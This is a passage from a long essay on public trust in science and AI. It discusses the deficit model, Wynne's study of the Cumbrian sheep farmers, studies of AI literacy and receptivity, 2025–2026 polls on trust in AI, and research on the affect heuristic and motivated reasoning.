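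The usual starting point is *The Public Understanding of Science*, a 1985 report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Its working group, chaired by the geneticist Walter Bodmer, argued that better public understanding of science would make the country more prosperous, improve people's decisions and enrich their lives. The group told scientists that they had a duty to communicate. It wanted public understanding to bring more than approval of science, though critics later introduced the phrase "deficit model".

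The model appeals to institutions partly because people do sometimes reject useful things out of ignorance. It also offers a remedy that an institution can buy and control, such as a campaign to inform its critics. A company that thinks its critics are already well informed may have to change the product or who profits from it.

### A correlation of 0.08

*Science Knowledge and Attitudes Across Cultures*, a 2008 meta-analysis by Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, is the largest test. They combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries that quizzed people on scientific facts and asked what they thought of science. After adjusting for differences such as education, they found a correlation of about 0.08 between general knowledge and favourable general attitudes, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

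About 0.6% of the variation in attitudes goes with knowledge, a share found by squaring the correlation. If knowledge and attitudes both follow a bell curve, around 53% of people with above-average knowledge have an above-average opinion of science, compared with 47% of everyone else. Even if the whole link were causal, education that lifted someone from the middle of the population in knowledge to the top sixth would move their attitude from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

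Quizzes measure knowledge crudely, which makes correlations look smaller than they are. But even if the true correlation were double the measured one, a campaign based on it would still achieve little. Allum and colleagues also found that the link varied little between countries and more between fields of science, so an average for "science" is a poor guide to any one technology.

Evans and Durant had already found in 1995 that the direction of the relationship between knowledge and support can change too. In their British survey, people who knew more science were slightly more favourable to science in general but less supportive of morally contested research, such as work on human embryos. Their attitudes were also more consistent and discriminating. This pattern is closer to better resolution than to greater trust, although objecting to embryo research is a moral judgment, not an estimate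 of how often the research succeeds.

### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986, rain in early May brought radioactive caesium down on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. British officials first said that the effects would be slight and soon pass. On 20 June they banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, saying the ban would last three weeks, but in July they extended it indefinitely. Some farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

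The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and explained the mistake in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). Scientists had based the three-week forecast on how caesium behaves in clay soils, where it binds to the clay and little of it enters plants. Caesium stays mobile in the acid, peaty soils of the Cumbrian hills, so the grass took it up, the sheep ate the grass, and the contamination lasted for years. The scientists had applied a sound result to soils where it didn't hold, and officials had passed on the forecast with little sign of doubt.

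Farmers saw other errors firsthand. Scientists tested whether bentonite, a clay mineral, would bind the caesium by spreading it on plots of land and fencing sheep in. Farmers warned that sheep used to open hills would not thrive in enclosures, which would spoil the comparison. The scientists later abandoned the experiment. The restricted area also shrank to hills near the Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Officials blamed Chernobyl for the caesium, but many farmers suspected the Sellafield fire. Later measurements indicated that only about half of it came from Chernobyl.

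These farmers had watched specific experts make specific mistakes and trusted them less afterwards, as calibrated trust requires. A general survey might have recorded the farmers as people who distrusted experts and knew little physics. Leaflets about radiation would not have won back their trust, because the leaflets would have come from the people who had been wrong about the soil.

Wynne's case is only one dispute, and the experts in it did unusually badly. The farmers also knew their land and animals well enough to catch the experts' errors, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

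The case also does not show that information is useless. In *Science in Society* (2004), Sturgis and Allum reanalysed a 1996 British survey and found that scientific knowledge helped predict people's attitudes, though how strongly depended on their political knowledge. Information should also have more effect when people have no settled opinion and the dispute is about a fact. The farmers and the officials both badly needed to know how caesium behaves in peat.

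### Tested knowledge and willingness to use AI

In seven studies reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it. Most people expect the opposite, in line with the deficit model. When the researchers first asked four groups whether people who know more about AI want to use it more, between 64% and 74% of each group thought so. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at knowledgeable customers.

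"Receptivity" in these studies means an inclination to use AI, so it is closer to reliance than to trust. Tully and colleagues measured literacy with two multiple-choice tests, one of 25 questions and another of 17. In one study, 234 American undergraduates took the longer test, saw an essay that ChatGPT had written, and rated how they would use such a tool for four assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (hand in the result as written). Students who answered ten more questions correctly gave ratings about half a point lower on average. Perhaps better students need less help, but among 401 online workers, those with higher literacy also reported using AI tools less often in the past six months, even after adjustment for general knowledge.

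The proposed explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. In a sample of 1,000, people with lower scores thought AI was less capable and feared it more, but they also found it more magical, felt more awe, and were slightly more eager to use it. If that is right, it is a problem for calibration, because the people most attracted to AI were not those who expected it to perform best.

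In the last study, which is the most useful here, Tully and colleagues gave 1,006 people one of two lists of ten tasks and asked whether they would prefer a human or an AI to make the key decisions. One list had tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial. The other had matching tasks that do not, such as checking a news outlet's sources. People with higher AI literacy were less receptive to AI for the first list and more receptive for the second. The published coefficients imply that people one standard deviation above average in literacy rated AI about 1.7 points higher for the second list than for the first on a seven-point scale, compared with about 0.6 points higher for people one standard deviation below average.

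More literate people therefore distinguished more sharply between tasks, as Evans and Durant's more knowledgeable respondents did between kinds of research. Tully and colleagues did not measure how well AI performs either set of tasks, so it is unknown whether these people distinguished correctly.

Careless answers could inflate the general finding. People who click at random score badly on a literacy test and give middling answers about AI, so wherever most people are unreceptive, careless respondents will seem both less knowledgeable and more receptive than others. In the student study, 42% failed an attention check. Excluding them did not change the significance of the result, so carelessness is unlikely to explain all of it. The comparison of 27 countries is weaker evidence still. Its measure of literacy counts such things as AI job titles and programming activity, which describe a country's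 AI industry better than its average adult, and adjusting for human development reduced the estimate by about 40%. Tully and colleagues also measured literacy without trying to change it, so their results do not show that teaching people about AI would make them less receptive.

### Why self-rated knowledge can point the other way

People who say they know more about AI usually trust it more. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 American adults by telephone from 19 to 23 March 2026, asking how much of the time they think they can "trust the information generated by ...". Of those who said they knew a great deal about AI, 25% answered most or almost all of the time, compared with 12% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

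Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Beyond the machine*, found something similar in surveys of 2,195 people in Japan and 1,040 in the United Kingdom in November 2024. People who agreed more strongly with the statement "I know how AI technology can help me" trusted AI more. But that statement is partly about benefits, and in the British data the link nearly disappeared once the analysis controlled for optimism about AI. A university degree is a rough sign of knowledge that doesn't depend on self-assessment. People with a degree trusted AI slightly less in Japan, and also in Britain in the models with more variables.

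People's ratings of their own AI knowledge can be almost unrelated to their test scores. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 American adults in July 2026. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. Researchers then asked everyone to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users averaged 49% correct and all adults 48%, which is no better than guessing if each question had only two possible answers.

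A woman might use a chatbot every day, say she understands AI well and get 5 of the 12 statements right, while her brother seldom uses one, rates his knowledge as average and gets 9 right. If she trusts AI more than he does, the pair would suggest that knowledge goes with trust in a survey that relies on self-ratings, but the opposite in one that uses the test. Causation may also run the other way, since people who like AI use it more and come to feel that they understand it.

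People who say they know more about AI don't have a better opinion of it on every question, either. In the Quinnipiac poll, half of those who claimed to know a great deal were very concerned about AI, compared with 31% of those who claimed to know hardly anything. Those who claimed to know a great deal were also more likely to think that the people leading AI's development do not represent their interests (64% against 29%), but mainly because fewer of them said they didn't know enough to answer. Among people who took a position, nearly nine in ten or more thought so at every level of claimed knowledge.

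None of these measures covers what a user most needs to know, which is how often a particular AI system is wrong on a particular kind of question. A person could pass every test of AI literacy without knowing how often a given chatbot gets tax questions wrong.

### Use and trust over time

Trust in AI is more strongly linked to use than to knowledge. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, includes a poll of 1,090 American adults from 7 to 9 November 2025. Of those who used AI daily in their personal lives, 80% had "some" or "a lot" of trust in the information it provides, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never used it. NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to start using it.

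If using AI created trust, trust should rise as use spreads. In NORC's surveys, the share of adults who never used AI personally fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. If new users had come to trust AI as much as existing users did on average, overall trust would have risen by about seven points, from 43% to 50%. NORC did not ask about trust in April, but Quinnipiac did, and its trust figures had hardly changed by March 2026, although the share of people using AI for research had risen from 37% to 51%. Either the new users were more doubtful than earlier ones, or something else was lowering trust.

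Other polls show use rising while attitudes stay flat or get worse. The Pew Research Center has long asked people how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the latest results.

| Poll | Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | How much of the time can you trust information generated by AI? | April 2025: about the same | March 2026: 21% most or almost all of the time |
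| Laughlin | In general, how much do you trust AI, if at all? | August 2025: 27% not at all | May 2026: 36% not at all |
| Laughlin | Do you trust this AI brand to do the right thing? | October 2025: net 12.1 | April 2026: net 8.5 |
| Gallup | How much do you trust businesses to use AI responsibly? | 2025: 31% a lot or some | 2026: 27% a lot or some |
| Rutgers University | Are you confident that AI will act in the public interest? | Late 2024: about the same | July 2026: 46% confident |
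| McClain and Park | Does more AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 2025: 50% more concerned | June 2026: 52% more concerned |
| Navigator Research | Is your view of AI favourable? | September 2026: 42% favourable | October 2026: 46% favourable |

The table shortens the questions, and the levels in different rows are not comparable. NORC and Quinnipiac both asked about trust in information from AI, but NORC found that 50% had at least some trust, while Quinnipiac found that 21% trusted it at least most of the time. Someone who thinks AI is often right but sometimes badly wrong could count as trusting in NORC's survey and distrusting in Quinnipiac's.

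The starting date also affects whether trust appears to have risen or fallen. Laughlin's brand measure is the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it, averaged over ten AI brands. It rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to 12.1 in October, then fell, but in April 2026 it was still higher than in January 2025. On average, 58% of people had no opinion of a given brand.

Pew's yearly figures, reprinted by The Living Library, show that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has since stayed between 50% and 52%. Laughlin reports that chatbot use rose from 31% to 49% between May 2024 and April 2026. Concern had therefore levelled off before much of the growth in use, and that growth did little to change it.

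Young adults are an exception. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that 55% of those under 30 were more concerned than excited in 2026, up 24 points from 2021. Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20% among adults under 30 in one year. Among all Americans, the share who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70% over two years. Their trust in businesses to use AI responsibly was also somewhat higher in 2026 than in 2024, because it rose more up to 2025 than it fell afterward.

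Differences between countries are much larger than these changes. In Laughlin's data, net trust in ChatGPT was 80 in Nigeria, 73 in India, 18 in the United States, 11 in the United Kingdom and 3 in Canada. People in all five countries use much the same product. Language models have generally worked best in English, yet net trust averaged only about 10 across the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. The survey question is whether ChatGPT will "do the right thing", which covers more than accuracy, but reliability seems unlikely to explain the 77-point gap between Nigeria and Canada. *Americans Lead the World in AI Anxiety, Pew Study Shows* (Jungco, 2025) reports that a median of 34% of adults across 25 countries were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with nearly half in the United States.

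In Japan, use and trust did rise together. ChatGPT and Gemini each increased their share of users there by more than 15 points in the year to April 2026, and net trust in both rose. Laughlin presents this as a takeoff in trust, but ChatGPT's net trust score in Japan was only 21, three points above the American figure.

### Acting on answers without checking

People can act on an AI system's answer without much trust in it. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 American adults from 27 to 30 May 2026. Only 16% trusted AI "a lot" to provide accurate information. In the previous seven days, about 25% had acted on an AI answer without checking it elsewhere. So at least nine adults in every hundred had done so without trusting AI a lot. (The network released the poll for a gala with sponsors that included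 Anthropic, Amazon and Build American AI.)

Heavy users were the most likely to act on an unchecked answer. Of the 18% of adults who used AI several times a day, 58% had done so that week. Daily users were also more likely to say they always check, at 34% compared with 15% of all adults. Both can be true because someone who asks a chatbot 50 questions a week has many more chances to skip a check than someone who asks two.

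The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems. But among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of it. Employees who never check the output will miss some mistakes, so the true share who made them could be higher.

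A Pew survey of 3,488 American adults from 22 to 28 June 2026 found both wariness and use of AI in health. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% were uncomfortable with AI being part of healthcare tasks like diagnosis and treatment. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports from the same survey that 34% used chatbots for health and 25% used them to diagnose symptoms. People who were more concerned than excited about AI made up 52% of adults, and 21% of them used chatbots for health. Roughly one in three people who used chatbots for health was therefore more concerned than excited about AI.

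Of these health users, 95% found the information at least somewhat helpful. That is weak evidence of reliability, because people can find a clear and reassuring answer helpful even when it is wrong. Many also had reasons to use a chatbot that didn't require much trust. Of all adults, 28% said they used one to get health information quickly, and 22% because it was cheap or free. At work, people may have to use AI whether or not they trust it, since 31% of employed people in the Rutgers survey said their job required it.

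Skipping a check is sometimes reasonable. If a system is right 95% of the time and a check would catch every error, checking is worthwhile only when an error would be more than 20 times as bad as the effort of checking. That justifies checking a drug dose but probably not a recipe. But people need to know the error rate to make this judgment, and none of these surveys asked whether those who skipped checks had any idea of it. A company that takes low trust in a poll to mean people are too cautious with AI may be wrong about how they use it.

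### Two explanations for falling trust

Some measures of trust fell between 2025 and 2026. People may have used AI more, come across its mistakes and trusted it less, as the Cumbrian farmers did with the experts. If so, the drop would reflect how reliable AI is. Or they may have been reacting to how AI companies behave, to the threat to jobs and to the news. In that case, their lower trust might reflect trustworthiness in a broader sense, or only the news coverage.

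The first explanation depends on people having seen AI make mistakes, and many have. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, and 53% said they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. About three-quarters agreed that even a definitive answer from AI might be wrong. Only 18% believed that a well-written prompt will always get the truth.

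Confidence in AI's accuracy mostly did not fall, as it should have if mistakes were driving the decline. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about information stayed level. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who think AI is worse than people at giving financial advice fell by six points between 2023 and 2026, and for medical advice it fell by five. People's views of AI's effects did get worse. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, although some of that increase came from people who had previously given no opinion. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%.

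Users could be learning which systems to trust even if average trust stays the same. Suppose half of users have a good system and come to trust it more, while the other half have a bad one and come to trust it less by the same amount. Their trust would become far more accurate, but the average would not change, so polls that ask about "AI" in general could not detect the improvement.

Distrust of technology companies is common, which is consistent with the second explanation. Ludwig (2026), in *Key finding*, reports that few Americans have confidence in technology company leaders to act in the public's interest. In Laughlin's survey, only 13% said that AI companies are upfront about the limitations and risks of their products. Laughlin notes that trust in AI brands began to fall in late 2025, during a run of bad news about layoffs, chatbots' effects on mental health, privacy and deepfakes.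 The timing fits the second explanation, but AI use was growing in the same months, so timing alone cannot show whether the decline came from the headlines or from people's experience with AI.

Job fears are a less convincing cause of distrust in AI than they seem. Pickering and colleagues expected people who thought AI would replace them at work to trust it less. In Britain they found no clear relationship, and in Japan those people trusted AI slightly more. This is plausible, because anyone who expects AI to take over their whole job must think it can do the job. However, the surveys predate the American decline, and people may worry more about jobs in general than about their own. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, while 70% of adults expected fewer jobs overall.

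The rise in favourability that Navigator Research recorded in October 2026 looks more like a response to events than to experience. It happened within a month, soon after a White House summit with technology companies, and few people's experience of AI can have changed much in that time. Net favourability rose by 22 points among men aged 55 and over. A swing that large in one group could be partly sampling error, and it only returned these men to about their December 2025 level.

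On balance, the polls suggest that company conduct, social effects and news reduced trust more than experience of errors did, since opinions about accuracy held up better than opinions about consequences. This evidence is not conclusive, because most published trends compare different samples or report only totals, so they do not show whether the people who caught AI in a mistake are the ones who lost trust. People also choose how much to use AI. Those who stop after a bad experience are no longer counted as daily users, so daily use appears to build more trust than it does.

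The two explanations overlap as well. When the news reports that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, the system has failed, the company may have released it too early, and millions of people hear about an error they did not experience. A poll question about trust combines people's reactions to all of this in one answer. Researchers could learn more by following the same people for a year, giving a randomly chosen group access to AI, and recording how often the systems they used were wrong.

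## Why good news changes judgments of risk, and whom it persuades

Psychologists have studied two processes that could explain how a favourable story about AI changes someone's mind, which polls cannot show even when they record a rise in trust. When people use the affect heuristic, they judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing from one overall good or bad feeling about it, so a message about AI's benefits can make AI seem safer without mentioning safety. When people engage in motivated reasoning, they weigh evidence so as to reach a conclusion they already favour, so the message will mostly persuade those already inclined to like AI.

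### Seeing more benefit and less risk

People tend to see familiar hazards as safer when they consider them useful. They rate vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays high on benefit and low on risk, and smoking, alcohol and food additives the other way round. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, examined this pattern with two measures and found it robust. They also found that people who liked an activity or technology tended to think its benefits high and its risks low, while those who disliked it tended to think the opposite.

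A comparison between technologies is weak evidence of a mistake, because vaccines really are both safer and more useful than cigarettes. A comparison between people reveals more. Everyone who rates nuclear power is rating the same reactors, so if people who see more benefit in them also see less risk, the reactors cannot be the reason. (People may still know different facts about reactors, or live at different distances from one.)

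Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) argue in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that risk and benefit tend to rise together in reality. Societies put up with dangerous activities such as surgery and driving because they are useful, and usually ban anything that is both dangerous and useless. The researchers suggest that people nonetheless link high benefit with low risk because consulting a feeling is quicker than weighing pros and cons. A rival explanation was that people rating a technology's risk deliberately work out how far its risks exceed its benefits and report the difference, which would produce the same pattern without relying on feelings.

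Finucane and colleagues used time pressure to try to distinguish between the two explanations, since it should hamper calculation more than feeling. They had 54 psychology students at the University of Western Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to pesticides, on seven-point scales. About half the students had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the rest had no time limit.

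For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between the students' risk and benefit ratings. It averaged -0.37 among the hurried students and -0.12 among the others, and time pressure made it more negative for 19 of the 23 items. They also calculated a correlation across items for each student, leaving out cigarettes and solar power as extreme cases. These correlations averaged -0.45 for the hurried students and -0.33 for the others, a difference that was borderline significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.05) and would not be significant in a two-sided test. The time limit was also mild, with hurried students taking about 4.4 seconds per rating and unhurried students about 5.5, so the result depends on roughly one second of thinking time in a small sample.

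### Reading only about benefits

Finucane and colleagues' second experiment was more like an advertising campaign. Just over 200 undergraduates at the University of Oregon rated the benefits and risks of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives for American society on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. One group read that all three technologies had high benefits, another that they had low benefits, a third that they had high risks and a fourth that they had low risks. The instructions said that the technologies also had risks (or benefits) that the texts would not cover.

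The high-benefit text about nuclear power is effectively a benefit message. It describes freedom from imported oil, an almost unlimited supply of electricity and economic growth, and leaves out accidents and radioactive waste. Readers who judged benefits and risks separately would have changed only their rating of the benefits.

On average, readers usually changed both their risk and benefit ratings. The text about nuclear power's good safety record lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61, as intended, but also raised its average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02. The rating that the text did not address moved in the predicted direction in ten of the 12 comparisons, which covered four kinds of text for each of three technologies. The exceptions were the low-benefit texts about nuclear power and food preservatives, which did not make either technology seem riskier.

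Individual readers' ratings followed the predicted pattern much less consistently than the averages did. The texts moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the reader's other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31%, and moved the opposite way in 23%. The affect heuristic therefore describes an average tendency, and many people judged risk and benefit separately.

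Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with the same texts and a far larger sample of 776 people in the United States and 776 in the United Kingdom. They registered their plans in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the data. The table gives the average change, on the ten-point scale, in the rating of risk or benefit, whichever the text did not discuss.

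| Text presented | Quantity not discussed | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Fall | -1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Fall | -0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Rise | -0.14 |

The third row matters most for campaigns about AI. People who read only about a technology's benefits then rated it 0.62 points less risky. Some of that drop may have come from rating the same thing twice, since no group gave two ratings without reading a text in between. But the researchers assigned the high-benefit and low-benefit texts at random, so the two can be compared fairly, and the high-benefit text lowered perceived risk by 0.48 points more than the low-benefit text did. Half a point out of ten is a modest effect, but it came from one paragraph, and a campaign would repeat its message many times.

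The bottom row is a problem for the theory. The low-benefit text made people think the technologies were less beneficial. If one feeling governed both judgments, the text should also have made the technologies seem riskier, but it did not. Some of the Oregon students had not raised their risk judgments either. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of low benefits may cause little feeling, or that people may know that useless technologies are seldom dangerous.

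Efendic and colleagues also point out that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the effect. Some people may take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good, in which case the two scales measure almost the same thing. The pattern also doesn't always appear. Efendic and colleagues cite 2019 work by Martina Raue and colleagues as a case where it did not. That year, Raue's team published a survey of nearly 1,500 people about self-driving cars. People with more negative feelings about ordinary driving saw both more risk and more benefit in self-driving cars. The added benefit makes sense, because someone who finds driving frightening has more to gain from a car that drives itself.

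Americans' views of AI are also more mixed than a single good or bad feeling would produce. In the October 2025 survey by Eom and colleagues, 86% of adults thought AI would be at least somewhat risky for society and 75% thought it would be at least somewhat beneficial, so at least six in ten must have thought both. People aged 26 to 35 were more likely than people over 65 to see both large risks (53% against 44%) and large benefits (31% against 20%). People with the most confidence in science were twice as likely as those with the least to expect large benefits (37% against 18%), but almost as likely to expect large risks (48% against 53%). Only the difference between men and women fits the affect heuristic well, because men saw more benefit and less risk.

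Group figures like these can hide a negative correlation across individuals, and they don't show how anyone would react to a new message. But they suggest that most people can hold both a good and a bad opinion of AI when asked about both in a questionnaire. Someone deciding in a few seconds whether to act on a chatbot's answer has less opportunity to consider both.

### When good news is evidence of safety

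People can sometimes reasonably infer low risk from high benefit. Companies and regulators tend to withdraw harmful products, so a product that has helped many people for years is probably not very dangerous. For some AI systems, benefit and risk also depend on the same error rate. A program that misses fewer tumours, without raising more false alarms, is both more useful and safer. If an AI system cuts a hospital's total sepsis deaths by a fifth, that figure already accounts for any sepsis deaths the system caused.

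Because harmful products tend to disappear, people are right to feel safer with a product that has survived, but they shouldn't infer that the more beneficial survivors are safer. Suppose every product has a benefit and a risk, each scored from 1 to 10 and unrelated to each other, and regulators ban any product whose risk equals or exceeds its benefit. The average risk of the products on the market falls from 5.5 to about 3.7. Among these, products with a benefit of 4 have risks from 1 to 3, averaging 2, while products with a benefit of 10 have risks from 1 to 9, averaging 5. The more beneficial products are riskier on average because regulators tolerate more danger from them. Someone who already knows that a product is on the market, and then learns that it is extremely useful, should therefore expect more risk from it.

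The inference also fails when nobody has had the time or information to withdraw a harmful product. Vioxx, a painkiller that went on sale in 1999, relieved the pain of millions of patients, but its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Feeling better gave patients good evidence that the drug worked, but no evidence about its effect on their hearts.

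AI products often have short track records, because companies replace or update them every few months. Their harms may also fall on people who have no power to withdraw the product, so that whoever decides whether to keep it sees its benefit but not its risk. For example, an employer who saves time with a program that screens job applications will keep using it, while the good candidates it wrongly rejects never find out why.

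The affect heuristic predicts that good news will raise the level of trust, because people who feel better about AI will expect it to fail less often. It predicts no improvement in resolution when that feeling spreads from one use of AI to others, as it may have done from energy savings in buildings to chatbots. Good news about particular systems could even worsen resolution, because the most exciting uses of AI are often the hardest. Finding pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis is more exciting than spotting a broken wrist on an X-ray, but a program will probably make more mistakes doing it. People who went by their excitement would then trust the less reliable program more.

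### How values and first impressions colour the facts

The people who receive a message also differ, and in the 2000s researchers studied how much that matters in the case of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Few Americans knew anything about it. Those who said they did were much more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks, so some observers concluded that support would grow as people learned more. This "familiarity hypothesis" is close to the deficit model.

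In *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), Dan Kahan and colleagues asked about 1,850 Americans whether the benefits or the risks of nanotechnology were greater. Some first read only a sentence saying what nanotechnology is. Others also read two paragraphs of similar length, one about its possible benefits and one about its possible risks. The researchers had also measured each person's cultural outlook, meaning their views on how society should be organised, and were most interested in two types. Hierarchical individualists respect rank and authority and want people left free to look after themselves. Egalitarian communitarians want equality and collective responsibility.

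Among people who had read only the definition, roughly six in ten of each type expected the benefits to be greater. Among people who had read the balanced paragraphs, well over eight in ten hierarchical individualists expected this, but only about one in four egalitarian communitarians did. The same information had pushed the two groups in opposite directions, so the researchers would have missed most of the effect if they had looked only at the average.

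People who knew about nanotechnology tended to like it, but Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008) concluded in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* that familiarity was not the cause. People with individualistic values, among others, were more inclined both to view nanotechnology favourably and to learn about it. Values may likewise explain why some people who say they know a lot about AI also trust it.

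Recently formed opinions, like values, can influence how people interpret new facts. The political scientists James Druckman and Toby Bolsen showed this in *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies* (2011), using genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon with possible uses in solar cells. They recruited voters leaving polling places near Chicago on Election Day in 2008 and randomly assigned them to read different arguments for or against these technologies. Some arguments came with a fact. For example, one group read that the most important thing about nanotubes was their effect on the cost and supply of energy, while another read the same argument and was also told that a study had found nanotubes would double the efficiency of solar cells.

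Druckman and Bolsen found that adding a fact to an argument made it little more persuasive. Some days later, they asked the same participants to assess more facts. People who had come to support a technology found favourable facts more convincing than unfavourable ones, and tended to read neutral facts as favourable. People who had come to oppose it did the reverse.

This could give early advertising a lasting advantage. If someone first hears about an AI system's benefits, a later report of its error rate may seem less serious. The advantage would be smaller for AI in general, since nearly everyone has already heard something about it. It might be large for a new product in a field where people have no opinion yet, such as software that sets insurance premiums.

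People do not always reason this way. In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook tested how Americans judged an energy law when they knew which party supported it. How much party loyalty influenced their judgments depended on whether the researchers had explicitly encouraged them to form an accurate opinion, and on whether the law had some support from both parties. A patient choosing between two diagnostic tools has a stronger reason to be accurate than someone telling a pollster about "AI", who loses nothing by being wrong.

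### Opposed groups often move together

Alexander Coppock, another political scientist, has challenged the idea that information drives people apart. In three large experiments published in 2020, he and Andrew Guess showed Americans evidence or arguments about gun control, the minimum wage or the death penalty. They found no sign that people who disagreed with the evidence moved away from it, as they would have if motivated reasoning were as strong as many people believe. In his book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock examined many more experiments and found that people on both sides of an issue usually move a little toward the evidence, by similar amounts, so they stay about as far apart as before.

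Coppock's results are compatible with much of what Druckman and Bolsen found, because people in Coppock's experiments often rated unwelcome evidence as weak but still changed their minds slightly. The results are harder to reconcile with Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, in which the two groups moved in opposite directions. One difference is that Kahan's readers received arguments on both sides, so each group could give more weight to the paragraph that fitted its outlook. Most of the information in Coppock's experiments supported one side, as it does in an advertisement. Coppock's results are therefore the better guide to benefit messages, and they suggest that such messages would make both critics and supporters of AI slightly more favourable towards it.

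It is also unclear whether motives are involved at all. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that common experimental designs cannot separate a wish to reach a certain conclusion from a difference in what people already believed. In one such design, researchers describe the same study to everyone but vary its result, then check whether people think better of the study when the result suits their politics. But varying the result also changes how surprising people find it, and a surprising result is a legitimate reason to doubt a study.

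Suppose a study finds a diagnostic program more accurate than doctors. Before seeing the result, an optimist thought there was an 80% chance that the program was more accurate, and a sceptic thought there was a 20% chance. Both gave the study a 50% chance of being sound, and they agree that a sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time and a flawed one half the time. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, the optimist should now put the chance that the study is sound at 60%, and the sceptic at 34%. They judge the same study differently even though neither wants a particular answer.

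Both should also become more confident in the program, with the optimist going from 80% to 90% and the sceptic from 20% to 37%. The sceptic thinks less of the study than the optimist does but changes their mind more, which is close to the pattern Coppock describes.

The objection also applies to the nanotechnology experiment, despite its different design. Kahan's team randomly chose who read the paragraphs, so they can be confident that the information caused the division. But they did not assign anyone a cultural outlook or a motive. A person who knew nothing about nanotechnology might have learned from the paragraphs that it resembled other industrial technologies, and then applied their existing opinion of those. If that opinion came from long experience of how companies handle pollution, it would be odd to call it bias.

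A better record or an independent test could persuade people who distrust a company's claims because they believe it has misled them before. Better evidence will achieve less with people who distrust the claims because accepting them would feel like siding with their opponents. For them, who presents the evidence may matter more.

### Party differences over AI

For several years, party loyalty had little to do with what Americans thought of AI. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) compared views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, using a panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025. People saw AI scientists most negatively, mainly because they thought AI research was having unintended consequences. But political ideology and the media people followed predicted views of AI scientists much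 less well than views of climate scientists. Similarly, Eom and colleagues found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans in October 2025 thought AI was mostly or very risky for society.

By September 2026, Democrats were clearly more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious. An Economist/YouGov poll reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) put the shares at 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. A month later, Navigator Research found that Republicans viewed AI more favourably than Americans overall.

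These surveys asked about different things, so they don't show that AI became a partisan subject within a year. Someone can respect AI scientists and still think that AI is very dangerous. Walter and colleagues also measured how well ideology predicts a set of opinions, not the difference between two parties' answers to one question. Other polls show that the gap between the parties depends heavily on the question.

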